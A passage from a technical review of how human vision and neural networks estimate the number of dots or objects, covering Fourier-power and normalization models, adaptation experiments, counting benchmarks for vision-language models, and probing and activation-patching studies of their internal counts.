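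Park and Huber object that the frequency limit depends on the size of the dots, which the visual system could not know in advance. If the limit is instead the same for every image, the sum depends on dot size. The strength of a disc's stripes rises and falls repeatedly as frequency increases, and each rise and fall adds less to the sum than the one before. A fixed limit includes more of them for large dots than for small ones, so the sum grows roughly as the square root of the dots' diameter. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the visual system is unlikely to find the limit as they did. They suggest, among other possibilities, that it suppresses responses to the higher frequencies.

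Fourier power also contains no information about objects. Randomizing the phases of an image turns its dots into a cloudy texture with the same power, so a unit that tracked only Fourier power would respond equally to both images. Paul and colleagues therefore recommend phase scrambling, blurring, crowding, complex shapes and varied contrast as tests that separate number from Fourier power, unlike the usual controls for area, contour and density.

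### Adaptation in early visual areas

A moderate number of dots seems smaller after a person has looked at many dots, and larger after they have looked at a few. Burr and John Ross reported this effect, called adaptation to number, in 2008. It became one of the main arguments that vision represents number directly, because the senses adapt to colour and motion in a similar way.

Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues (2025), in *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses*, looked for numerosity adaptation in the areas whose activity follows Fourier power. Eight people watched displays in which the number of dots changed, interspersed with displays of either one dot or 20 dots. They reported white dots among the black ones and did not judge number. In every early visual area, activity increased less steeply with Fourier power when the interspersed displays held 20 dots than when they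 held one. This difference grew from V1 to later areas.

Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2018) argued in *Psychophysical evidence for the number sense*, based on an earlier scanning study, that adaptation changes responses in the intraparietal sulcus but not at early stages. Zhang and colleagues' result counts against the claim about early stages, although fMRI is too slow to show whether the change starts in early areas or comes back to them from later ones. The result also weakens the argument from adaptation, because the visual system could be adapting to Fourier power rather than to number. Twenty dots have about four times the Fourier power of one.

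### Divisive normalization

Park and Huber's untrained layer gets a signal of number without a frequency limit that depends on the image. It relies on dividing each unit's output by its neighbours' activity, a step called divisive normalization:

Rᵢ = Dᵢ² / (1 + Σ ηᵢⱼ Dⱼ²)

Dᵢ is the output of unit i before normalization, and Rᵢ is its output afterwards. The sum runs over units of all filter sizes, and the weight ηᵢⱼ shrinks as the distance between units i and j grows.

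A simplified case shows why this favours number. Suppose all the units near one dot share the same pool with equal weights, and their squared outputs add up to 10. After normalization they contribute 10/11, or 0.91. A larger dot that raises the sum to 40 contributes 40/41, or 0.98, only 7 per cent more. Ten small dots far apart contribute 9.1 in total. Each separate dot therefore adds roughly the same amount, whatever its size. Two small dots close enough to share a pool would together contribute only 20/21, or 0.95, barely more than one dot alone.

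Spacing has little effect for a different reason, because its opposite effects on small and large filters largely cancel when responses are summed across filter sizes. Small filters respond more strongly when dots are further apart, because a neighbouring dot no longer falls in the part of the filter that inhibits the response. Large filters respond more strongly when dots are close together, because the cluster acts as one large blob.

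The layer also reproduces some human mistakes. Its total response was 6 per cent lower for irregularly placed dots than for regularly placed ones, and 3 per cent lower when the dots were grouped in pairs. It was up to 6 per cent lower when the dots varied in size, and people underestimate such displays by a similar amount. These biases are some evidence for the model, since Park and Huber did not build them in separately.

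Normalization therefore explains how a sum of responses to local contrast can act as an approximate measure of number. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in most deep networks. Nasr and colleagues' network had only a very weak normalization step. *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense* describes a network with random weights in which units inhibit their neighbours. The network's number-selective units show distance and size effects, but these effects are not specific to number.

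### Measuring what a judgement depends on

DeWind and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the approximate number system*, introduced the description of dot arrays by number, size and spacing. They wanted to account for the influence of non-numerical features, because estimates of a person's Weber fraction otherwise depend on how the experimenter controlled for them. On logarithmic axes, total area is an equal mix of number and size. Contour length and density are also combinations of the three quantities, apart from constants:

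- log contour length = ¾ log number + ¼ log size
- log density = ½ log number − ½ log spacing

Each quantity is thus a direction in a three-dimensional space. Total area and density are both 45 degrees from number, but contour length is only 18 degrees from it, which makes contour length the hardest of the three to tell apart from number. The weights of number, size and spacing in a person's choices also form a direction, and the choices follow most closely the quantity at the smallest angle to it.

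Testolin and colleagues used these angles to compare 40 students with 144 networks. The students saw two arrays of 7 to 28 dots for a quarter of a second and picked the more numerous one 83 per cent of the time.

| | Angle from number | Angle from contour length |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after one pass through their images | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |
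| Choices based only on contour length | 18.4° | 0° |

An earlier version of the paper, *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019), gives the networks' Weber fraction as 0.32 after one pass and 0.22 after 200. Children's choices similarly shift towards number between age four and adulthood. The trained networks' choices came closer to depending on number alone than the students' did, perhaps because the networks' read-out learned from thousands of pairs labelled with the correct answer, while the students got feedback only in a few practice trials.

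The networks' internal activity was less clearly numerical than their choices. Testolin and colleagues measured how much the activity differed between each pair of display types and correlated this with differences in number, contour and convex hull. For the best-performing design, the correlations after 200 passes were 0.33 for number, 0.33 for contour and 0.30 for hull. After one pass, the correlation with number was higher, at 0.51, but the correlation with hull was 0.69. Learning seems to have made number easier to separate from the other quantities without making it dominate the activity.

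Size and spacing barely affect Fourier power, so its direction in this space is almost the same as that of number. An observer who relied entirely on Fourier power would therefore appear to judge by number. Such an observer would also share the students' slight preference for widely spaced dots, because Fourier power rises a little with spacing. Similarly, the units that DeWind and Chuang and colleagues found in object-recognition networks were selective for number and not for size or spacing, but they could have been responding to a contrast statistic like Fourier power.

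### The dispute over human vision

Psychologists have debated similar explanations of how people judge number since at least the 1990s. Frank Durgin, Steven Dakin and Michael Morgan have argued that people judge number through texture or density. In Dakin and colleagues' model, observers compare the responses of filters for fine and coarse detail. *Number comparison under the Ebbinghaus illusion* cites their finding that a larger patch of dots looks both denser and more numerous, as one might expect if the two judgements share a mechanism. Burr, Giovanni Anobile and Guido Marco Cicchini maintain that vision has separate mechanisms for number, at least when the dots are not too crowded.

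Durgin argued that the visual system adapts to density rather than number, because a widely spread array has less effect than a dense one that covers the same area as the test dots. Burr and Ross replied that adaptation is local, so only the dots in the same part of the screen as the test matter. This is a fair reply, but number and density are proportional within a patch of fixed size, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Burr and Ross also thought that estimating number through a texture statistic was needlessly indirect, like counting cattle by counting their legs and dividing by four.

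When thin lines join pairs of dots in a display of 20 dots, people see about 15. The lines add contour and density, so an observer who relied on either should report more dots. Fourier power does not explain the effect either. Paul and colleagues found that a connected pair has more power than the two dots alone, and that rotating the line so that it no longer joins the dots leaves the power unchanged, even though people then see more dots.

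*Nonsymbolic numerosity in sets with illusory-contours* reports that people also give lower estimates when the connecting lines are illusory, suggested only by the shapes of the items. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* (2026) attributes the effect to grouping rather than to connected items drawing attention away from the rest of the display. The effect is the strongest evidence that human estimates depend on how the visual system divides a scene into objects, but it does not rule out a contrast statistic at an earlier stage. According to Paul and colleagues, the brain's first electrical response to such displays follows the actual number of dots, and the effect of connecting them appears only later.

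Burr describes a 2025 experiment by Adriano and Velde that used the Ehrenstein illusion, in which people see a disc in an empty gap surrounded by the ends of lines. Looking at many of these illusory discs changed how many ordinary dots people perceived afterwards, although the two kinds of display shared no spatial frequencies. A texture or Fourier statistic that adapts at particular frequencies could not produce this result.

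Adaptation also crosses the senses. Rapid series of tones make a later series of flashes seem less numerous, and tapping a finger quickly does the same for an array of dots. Durgin himself had suggested cross-modal experiments as a promising way to settle the question. The results are good evidence that people have a representation of number that isn't visual texture. They are little help in explaining how vision first obtains a number from an image, since the adaptation could take place after that step.

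In 2024, Yousif and colleagues raised a newer objection, proposing that the visual system filters out dots that appear where earlier dots had been because they are "old news". Grasso, Anobile and colleagues tested this in *Color-selective numerosity adaptation depends on the automatic categorization of colored information* (2025) by placing the test dots where adapting dots had just been. Adaptation reduced the apparent number by 36 per cent when all the dots were the same colour, and by 12 per cent when the test dots were a new colour. After adaptation to a mixture of red and green dots, the reduction did not differ significantly between green test dots that replaced green dots (16.5 per cent) and those that replaced red ones (14.6 per cent). On the "old news" account, the change of colour at each location should have mattered.

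Doubling the density of a patch and halving its area keeps the number of dots the same. Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2016), in *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in humans*, showed two people three patches of dots and asked which was the odd one out, without telling them what might differ. With 12 to 64 dots in the standard patches, they were about four times as sensitive to changes in number as to changes in area and density that left number constant. With 128 dots, they were less than twice as sensitive.

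Two people is a small sample, but other results agree. In *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in pre-school children*, the most sensitive direction for 42 young children was on average close to number, though it varied widely between children. Cicchini and colleagues also asked seven adults to judge density or area explicitly. With 12 dots, their judgements of density followed number more closely than density itself, and their judgements of area fell about halfway between area and number.

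People's thresholds make it unlikely that they judge number by multiplying separate estimates of density and area. If they did, and the errors in the two estimates were independent, the errors would add up and judgements of number would be less precise than judgements of density or area. With few dots, the thresholds for number were less than a quarter as large as those for density and area, though with 128 dots they were close to what multiplication predicts. This evidence doesn't rule out that people use Fourier power or a normalized sum of contrast. Both stay nearly constant when number does, so an observer who used either would show the same pattern.

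**Thresholds in dense displays.** At moderate densities, the smallest difference people can detect grows in proportion to number, following Weber's law. At high densities, it grows only with the square root of number. Suppose the change happens at 100 dots, where someone can just detect a difference of 20. At 400 dots in the same area, the threshold would be 80 under Weber's law but 40 under the square-root law.

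Burr puts the change at 2.3 dots per square degree in central vision and 0.5 at 15 degrees from the centre of gaze, where it is harder to see nearby items as separate. A degree is about half the width of a thumb at arm's length. The earlier review by Burr and colleagues gives a general figure of about 0.3, so the boundary is not precise. They say the two laws suggest two mechanisms but are "by no means proof". The connectedness effect supports the same division. Joining dots with lines lowered the apparent number by about 30 per cent in sparse displays, but by only 15 per cent in a display with 3.3 dots per square degree.

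Differences in display density may explain much of the disagreement. Burr and colleagues note that some of Dakin and Morgan's experiments used displays up to five times as dense as the point where one mechanism gives way to the other. Both sides could then be largely right about the displays they used. For sparse displays, the results with connected dots and illusory ones make a purely texture-based account hard to defend, but they are compatible with a contrast statistic that provides a first estimate before the visual system groups anything into objects.

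### Running these tests on networks

Researchers have run only some of these tests on networks, and mostly not on networks with number-selective units. The table shows the closest equivalents.

| Test | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting pairs of dots | Park and Huber's untrained layer | Response 6% lower, compared with up to 20% in people |
| Adapting to 20 or 5 dots before seeing 10 | The same layer with added normalization over time | Response 29% lower after 20 and 27% higher after 5 |
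| Packing very small dots densely | The same layer | Weaker effect of number, moderate effects of size and spacing |
| Comparing activity for different displays without a task | Testolin and colleagues' generative networks | Number affected the activity far more than size or spacing |
| Varying the contrast of the objects | Kondapaneni and Perona's network trained on actions | Under 1% errors with up to three objects |
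| Scrambling photographs | Wu and colleagues' decoder for AlexNet | Accuracy at chance for differences of up to three objects |

Park and Huber's layer shows adaptation even though it has no units tuned to number and retains only the strength of its total response to earlier dots, not how many there were. Adaptation to number in people is therefore weaker evidence for number-tuned cells than it first seemed. An ordinary image-recognition network could not adapt, because it keeps no trace of the previous image.

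The layer does not fully account for the effect of connecting dots. Its filters are round, and Park and Huber suggest that a further layer with elongated filters might group two dots and the line between them into one shape. A deep network has many such filters, so it might show a stronger effect. This remains unclear because Nasr and colleagues, the KAIST team, and Zhang and Wu all tested their networks on separate items. They also used at most 30 items per image, too few to test the square-root law.

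The results on contrast and scrambling come from networks or read-outs trained for particular tasks. Kondapaneni and Perona's network was trained on objects of varied contrast, so it would be expected to ignore contrast. Wu and colleagues' decoder used only AlexNet's output units, which respond to recognizable objects. Neither result shows whether number-selective units in a middle layer follow Fourier power. There is more reason to suspect that units in untrained networks do, since these networks seem to rely on summary statistics and fail on realistic scenes.

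Connecting dots with lines would be a good first test of these units because the explanations make opposite predictions. If a unit that responds most to eight separate dots follows contour length or Fourier power, lines between pairs of dots should shift its peak to fewer than eight dots, because each pair contributes more contour or power. If the unit responds to the number of separate objects, its peak should shift to more than eight dots. Adding bars of the same size that touch no dots would show how much of any shift comes from the extra ink.

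## Reading object counts from vision-language models

Image-recognition networks don't output counts, so researchers have had to train read-outs to get them. A vision-language model (VLM) can answer "how many?" directly. Researchers can look for the stage where a count goes wrong by comparing the model's answer with what a probe decodes from its activity.

### How well current models count

In 2025, vision-language models were reliable for small numbers and seemed to estimate larger ones. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, showed models images of one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or other simple pictures. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the right number 89 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4V 74 per cent. By a standard that psychologists use for young children, no model was reliable beyond four. The spread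 of the better models' errors roughly followed Weber's law.

Some newer models count plain dots far better. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, found that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact number for all 50 of their test images with up to 60 dots, and stayed at least 80 per cent accurate up to about 150 dots. On the same images, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5 mini 48 per cent. Photographs of 8 to 80 objects were harder, and no model got more than 52 per cent of them right.

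Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) pairs photographs with questions such as how many capsules remain in a blister pack. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8 per cent with high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3 per cent with low effort, and GPT-6.2 Sol 90.1 per cent with high effort. Judging by the scores, the test has about 74 questions, so the gap between the top two models is less than one question.

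Mirrors and glass still cause many errors. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv et al., 2026) tested 40 models on sets of related questions about such scenes, including how many cats are visible and how many there really are. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, answering every question correctly in 13 per cent of the sets. GPT-6 Astra did so in 3 per cent, and five people averaged 96 per cent.

A recent model may answer correctly without relying much on an internal code for number, because it can first work through the image in text. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for displays of 150 dots. When Jia and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning for GPT-5 mini, it counted reliably only up to two dots, down from seven. They also asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to show its reasoning for 30 displays of 80 or more dots. It tallied six displays row by row and got all six right.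 For the other 24, it added up estimates for each region and got the right total eight times.

Most work on how VLMs represent number uses smaller models with public weights, since researchers need access to the internal activity.

### A benchmark that varies size and spacing

Fu and colleagues tested seven vision-language models on 10,800 computer-generated images of apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background. Each image contained 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects. The models chose from a list of answers, and guessing would have been right about 8 per cent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 15.6 per cent for InternVL3-1B to 84.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Four models scored above 71 per cent and three below 28 per cent. The table gives the average accuracy of each group in the six conditions.

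| Condition | Total area as number rises | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects of fixed size | Rises | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Fixed total area | Constant | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Nearly fixed convex hull perimeter | Rises | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Plain silhouettes of fixed size | Rises | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Coloured dots of fixed size | Rises | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Grey dots of fixed size | Rises | 80.9% | 17.8% |

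Holding total area constant did not reduce accuracy, so the stronger models cannot have judged number by total area alone. Fixing the hull made no significant difference to either group. But the objects became more crowded as their number rose in all six conditions, including the one with a fixed hull, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether the models respond to density.

The weaker models improved by 12 percentage points when total area was fixed, probably in part because the objects were larger. The total area was 250,000 pixels, so an object shown alone had the area of a square 500 pixels wide, compared with 50 pixels in the standard images. CLIP shrinks each image from 1,024 pixels across to 224, which leaves a standard object about 11 pixels wide, a third of the width of one patch. Object size was also a clue to the count, because each object's area was inversely proportional to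 the number of objects.

A model can also score highly without counting exactly. From 7 to 74, each answer choice is about 1.6 times the one before, so a model whose estimates were typically off by 15 per cent would still pick the right one about 88 per cent of the time. The stronger models' accuracy fell from 86 per cent for numbers between 5 and 20 to 52 per cent for larger ones, and all the models underestimated numbers above 50. If the models followed Weber's law, their accuracy should have stayed roughly level from 5 to 100, because the choices are spaced by ratio.

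### What the probes could have read

Fu and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activity, from the first step of the image encoder to the last layer of the language model. Probes on the averaged patch tokens could decode number early in the encoder, and still could at its end in both stronger and weaker models. In the weaker models, the information faded in the later layers of the language model. The researchers conclude that differences in counting arise mainly there, not in the encoder.

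However, they trained the probes only on the coloured dots. Those were all the same size, so the probes could have been reading total area instead of number.

The way a vision transformer starts makes area an especially easy quantity to read. It turns each patch into a token by multiplying the patch's pixel values by a fixed set of weights, W, and adding a term for the patch's position. Since W is the same for every patch, averaging the tokens gives

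average token = W × (average patch) + constant

Every extra dot makes the average patch a little less white, so a probe could estimate the covered area before the encoder had compared any two patches or separated the dots from one another. The dots' different colours would add some error, but the 12 numbers are far enough apart that the probe could still distinguish them.

The CLS token's behavior also fits this explanation. It carried no information about number at first and gained some in later layers. It starts out the same for every image and collects information through attention, which takes weighted averages of the other tokens. Those averages could also provide information about the covered area.

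The confound also weakens the comparison between models. If the probes rely on area in both groups, their success does not show that the weaker models' encoders represent number as well as the stronger models' do. CLIP's encoder might register little besides how much of the image is coloured, and then the language model would not be the cause of the wrong answers.

The benchmark's images with fixed total area could be used to test whether a probe reads area or number. They all have exactly as much covered area as 100 standard dots, so a probe that reads area should output "100" for every image. Ideally the test would use dots instead of the apples, butterflies and people in the existing images. It would also need a set in which dot size varied at random, since a probe could otherwise estimate the number from dot size.

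The stronger models' answers are better evidence here than the probes. Those models scored 79 per cent when total area was constant, so they must have used something other than area. The probes do not show what that was or where in the model it arose.

### Counting past the training range

A model might represent a number of objects well but still fail to name it, if it has never learned to give that number as an answer for an image. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small VLM to test this. They first trained its language model to count characters in a text, up to 99. They then trained the whole VLM to count black stones in pictures of Go boards, but only up to 49, while continuing the text training. The boards also held white stones, which the model had to ignore. The numbers of black and white stones differed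 by up to 30, so the total did not reliably indicate how many were black.

After training, the model always gave the right answer for boards with up to 49 black stones. It was never right for 50 to 99 stones, though it could still count that many characters perfectly. Its wrong answers were mostly 49, 5 or 6, and sometimes it gave no answer. Its character counting broke down at 100, where its text training had stopped.

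To find out what the image encoder represented, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify whether each patch contained a black stone. They trained it only on boards with up to 49 black stones, then counted the patches it classified as containing one on each test board. This total, which they call the "hidden number", matched the true count up to 120.

The name is generous, because it was the researchers who did the adding. Their probe shows that the encoder keeps track of where the stones are, which is a precondition for counting them. An encoder could do this for 75 stones without representing 75 anywhere. Finding the stones was also easy, since each one was the size of a patch and a black patch differs from a white one in its raw pixels. The probe worked equally well in the layers of the language model, but that shows only that the tokens still marked individual stones there.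 (Within the trained range the model did depend on these tokens, since masking up to four of them nearly always lowered its answer by the same number.)

A comparison task gives better evidence of a total. The model received a board and a list of characters, and had to say whether there were as many black stones as characters. Its training again included no boards with more than 49 black stones. It was right more than 70 per cent of the time on boards with 50 to 99 black stones, where guessing would give 50 per cent, but fell to chance on boards with more. This comparison requires some measure of the whole board, though the measure may be rough, because a coarse estimate is enough to tell 75 stones from 40 characters. It could also be black area or density rather than number, since both rise in exact proportion to number when all stones are the same size and the board's size is fixed.

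### Separate codes for images and text

Pang and colleagues explain these results with their fractured magnitude hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a VLM learns separate codes for amounts in images and in text, with no common number scale to connect them. It would therefore attach the numeral "75" to 75 stones only if its training included that pairing.

Their main evidence comes from attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each move information between tokens in their own way. For each example, the researchers removed heads one at a time to find a small set that the model needed to answer correctly. In 74 per cent of cases, the sets for counting stones and for counting characters shared no heads.

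Whether 74 per cent is high depends on the size of the sets. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, as in the smallest GPT-2, would have 24 heads. Two random sets of two heads would have none in common 84 per cent of the time, and two random sets of three heads 66 per cent of the time. Without a chance level to compare it with, the 74 per cent is weak evidence that the model uses separate heads for its two ways of counting.

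The comparison task is evidence against the stronger form of the hypothesis. To match 75 stones with 75 characters, the model has to relate the two amounts, and it could do this even for numbers of stones it had not been trained on. It may have learned a link between the two codes that was good enough to compare amounts but not to name them.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned that answers to questions about boards stop at 49. Each numeral has its own weights in the model's output layer, and in training the numerals from 50 to 99 were never the right answer for an image. Thompson and colleagues' glimpsing network likewise could not report a sixth letter without a new output and more training. If this explanation is right, the failure comes from how the model learned to answer and does not show whether it has one number scale or two.

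Pang and colleagues then tested a full-sized model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on six-by-six boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy dropped quickly above five stones and was close to zero by 15. But the summed probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and its accuracy stayed above 99 per cent through the first 40 layers of the language model. When the model counted characters, it was often off by exactly one, while its answers for stones were widely scattered, like estimates.

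This confirms that a large model can represent every stone and still give the wrong count. But the cause is probably different from that in the small model. Qwen3-VL's training almost certainly included pictures of eight or ten things labeled with the right number, so a missing pairing between image and numeral can't easily explain failures at such low counts.

Fu and colleagues separately tested how the VLMs represent written numbers. They gave each VLM's language model sentences such as "The number is 7", for every number from 1 to 100, and found the main direction along which its activity varied. In the four stronger VLMs, the numbers lay nearly in order along this direction, with spacing closer to logarithmic than to even. The order was less clear on average in the weaker VLMs. But InternVL3-1B, which had the worst counting score, still had a fairly orderly number line, so representing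 written numbers well is not enough for counting objects.

Pang and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not close the gap and that models need a design that enforces a shared number scale. Gemini 3.7 Flash's exact counts of 60 or more dots make this conclusion harder to defend. The model's design and training are not public, so it might have such a scale, or it might count in text without one.

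### Errors in the last step

Models also miscount numbers that are common in their training data. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tested seven VLMs on one to nine coloured shapes on a black grid. Accuracy ranged from 21 per cent for CLIP to 75 per cent for PaliGemma 2, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Shape affected accuracy more than colour did. Averaged over the models, accuracy was about ten percentage points higher for circles than for squares, a difference that would not appear if the models responded only to number.

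The researchers trained linear probes on each layer of the five models that generate text. In the last layer, a probe could read the number of objects almost perfectly from the activity at the final token, where the model produces its answer. LLaVA-OneVision's own answers, based on the same activity, were about 30 points less accurate than the probe's. The other models showed a similar pattern.

The comparison is informative because the output layer is linear too. It gives every possible token t a score

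score(t) = wₜ · h

where h is the activity at the final token and wₜ is the list of weights for t. The model answers with the token that scores highest. A linear probe does the same calculation with weights fitted to the counting task. If the probe succeeds where the output layer fails, the number is present in a form that the output layer could use, but the weights for the numerals do not pick it out correctly.

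Alghisi and colleagues tested this by retraining only the model's output layer. For the test on shapes, they trained it on white shapes and coloured plus signs, in different positions from those in the test. For the test on photographs, they trained it on 3,000 other photographs.

| | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
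| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% | 66.6% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 81.1% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Retraining raised accuracy on shapes by 14 to 21 points, which is good evidence that many of the errors arise in the last step. But accuracy after retraining was only 78 per cent on average, and it should have been close to 100 per cent if the last layer encoded the number almost perfectly.

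The probe's score may be too high. Every arrangement of shapes appeared in 24 versions that differed only in shape and colour. If versions of the same arrangement appeared in both the training and test images, the probe could have identified the arrangement rather than the number of objects. The retrained output layer did not have this advantage, so its accuracy better indicates how much of the information carries over to new images. Part of its gain may come from removing a bias toward certain numerals, which would raise accuracy because all nine answers were equally common in the test.

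The gains on photographs were much smaller, at 3 to 8 points. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in appearance, so more of the errors probably arise before the last step. With the simple shapes, the probe may also have decoded the area covered or the density instead of the number, since both increased as more copies of the same shape were added to the grid.

A behavioural result from newer models supports the same conclusion. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes having a model list the objects in a crowded image before reporting the number of each type. This cut GPT-6.1's counting error by 85 per cent but increased Gemini 3.8's by 16 per cent. Listing can help only if a model finds more of the objects than its direct answer reflects, so the final step of reporting a count is not the main problem for every model.

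### Whether training on language steadies the code

If images and text have entirely separate number codes, learning from captions should not change how an image encoder represents number. In *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?*, Rivière, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared four vision transformers trained only to classify images with five CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They showed each model pairs of images with the same or different numbers of dots or rectangles, and at every layer calculated the cosine similarity between the two images' CLS tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

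In both kinds of model, images with the same number of items had more similar tokens than images with different numbers, by 0.016 on average after allowing for differences in total area. The effect grew towards the later layers. It was about 0.006 larger in the CLIP models (p = 0.03), where token similarity also fell more steeply as the difference in number increased.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of language, because the CLIP models were trained on about two billion images and the others on about 14 million. Rivière and colleagues argue that more data should also have made the CLIP models more sensitive to total area, but they were no more sensitive to it than the vision-only models, and with rectangles they were less sensitive. However, training without language can also help networks distinguish number from other quantities. The generative networks that Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues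 trained only to reproduce dot images got better at this as training went on.

Captions may also teach a model little about larger numbers. In two large collections of captioned images, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi found that numbers appear in captions much less often as they get larger, and that some of the captions they checked gave a number that did not match the picture. The dot images in the comparison held 7 to 28 dots, a range in which captions rarely give exact numbers.

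The vision-only models were also trained with language, since people had labelled their training images with about 22,000 category names. Those names identify kinds of objects, not how many there are, so the comparison is between category labels and captions. A cleaner experiment would train the same transformer twice on the same images, once with full captions and once with the number words removed. It would also vary density and contour length independently of number, because the analysis accounted only for total area.

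## Changing the internal count in vision-language models

Researchers mainly use activation patching and steering to find out which internal activity a VLM uses to produce its count. Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another run, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activity.

### Two experiments on a picture of five apples

Suppose a VLM receives a picture of five apples and answers "five". To patch the model's activity, a researcher first gives it a picture of three apples and stores the resulting activity. The researcher then runs the model on the five apples again but, at one layer, replaces the activity of certain tokens with the stored activity. If the answer becomes "three", the activity of those tokens at that layer helps determine the answer. Probing can't establish this because it only reads the activity and doesn't change it.

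An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because other tokens may carry the same information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine VLMs on pictures that conflicted with what the models had learned to expect. Patching only the last token, the usual method for text-only models, left 90 to 98 per cent of answers unchanged. Patching the whole token sequence had a much larger effect.

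Patching also copies every difference between the two pictures. Three apples cover less of the picture than five, so the new answer could come from a code for covered area. Patching all the image tokens at the first layer is bound to change the answer, because this amounts to swapping the pictures. It is more informative to find out which tokens are enough to change the answer, and at which layer patching them stops having an effect.

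Steering tests whether a direction in the model's activity represents a change in number. A researcher might subtract the average activity for five apples from the average for six, then add the difference while the model processes a picture of five. If the answer becomes "six", the later layers respond to that direction as they would to a larger number. Adding random directions of the same length shows whether any disturbance of that size would have had this effect. But a large change can produce activity that no picture would cause, so even a successful test may not show how the model normally counts.

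### A running count that can be moved

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied models as they counted one to nine repeated items, either words in a list, such as "apple, apple, apple", or simple shapes in an image. The main results come from the language model Qwen2.5 and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters.

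Their tool, CountScope, uses the model itself to read a number from an item's activity. The model receives a single placeholder item, such as one apple, and is asked how many there are. The researchers replace the placeholder's activity with that of, say, the fourth apple in a longer list. If the model answers "four", the fourth apple's activity contained that number in a form the model could use. Unlike a probe, CountScope has no classifier that could learn the task itself.

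The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to each item's own position in the sequence. In images, the sequence runs from left to right and top to bottom, the order in which the language model receives the image tokens.

| Position of the item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical words in a list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identical shapes in an image | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
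| Objects in photographs | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The pattern holds almost perfectly for words but much less closely for images. The fourth shape was more likely to produce "five" than "four", and the fourth and fifth objects in photographs most often produced "three" and "four", respectively.

Tests with several kinds of item suggest that an item's activity reflects a count rather than its position, although later objects also tend to be lower in the picture. In a list of two apples followed by three oranges, the activity at the last orange encoded three, not five. In images with several kinds of shape, CountScope also gave a higher probability to the count for a shape's own kind than to the total.

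To test whether the count continues from one item to the next, Hasani and colleagues moved items between contexts. For example, they would copy the activity of the last two objects in a picture of five over the first two objects in a picture of four. If the count started afresh, the answer would still be four. If it continued from five, the two remaining objects would bring it to seven:

answer = N(source) + N(target) − k

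Hasani and colleagues copied one, two or three objects. With the question after the image, Qwen2.5-VL gave the predicted answer average probabilities of 0.24, 0.49 and 0.54, respectively, and the original answer 0.56, 0.38 and 0.27. Hasani and colleagues conclude that each item updates the most recent count without the model going back over earlier items. But if this fully explained the results, copying one object should have been enough to change the answer.

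Stronger evidence suggests that the model instead answers with the largest number that any object carries. When the researchers replaced only the last object in a picture of three with the last object from a picture of five, the model tended to answer "five". When they did the reverse, it tended to answer "four", not "three". Across such swaps, the answer this rule predicts had an average probability of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the original answer. The "four" answers also count against the idea that every object carries the total, because the model would then have kept answering "five".

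### Where the count is and when it appears

In lists of words, the last item mattered most. Setting its activity to zero lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.95. In images, the region around the last object usually carried the total, but nearby objects often did too, probably because the image encoder exchanges information between all patches before the language model receives them.

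Background patches also carried much of the count. For images of 10 by 10 patches, background patches gave the correct number a probability of 0.61 in CountScope, compared with 0.42 for the patches containing objects. But an image of this size with five one-patch objects has 95 background patches, so the comparison does not show that a single background patch carries more of the count than an object does. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different task. Swapping the tokens of two squares did not reliably swap their order in the model's answer, but swapping the strips of image around them did.

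Object tokens can still be necessary. In a small VLM that Pang and colleagues trained on Go boards, masking three stones lowered the answer by three. The researchers changed the encoder's output, before the language model could spread information to other tokens.

Hasani and colleagues also ran CountScope using activity only up to a given layer. The numbers from one to nine became readable in order, from about layer 5 to layer 16. They infer that larger counts need more layers. This would happen if each object's number depended on the previous object's number. Each step would then take at least one layer, because a token can only use information from other tokens in earlier layers.

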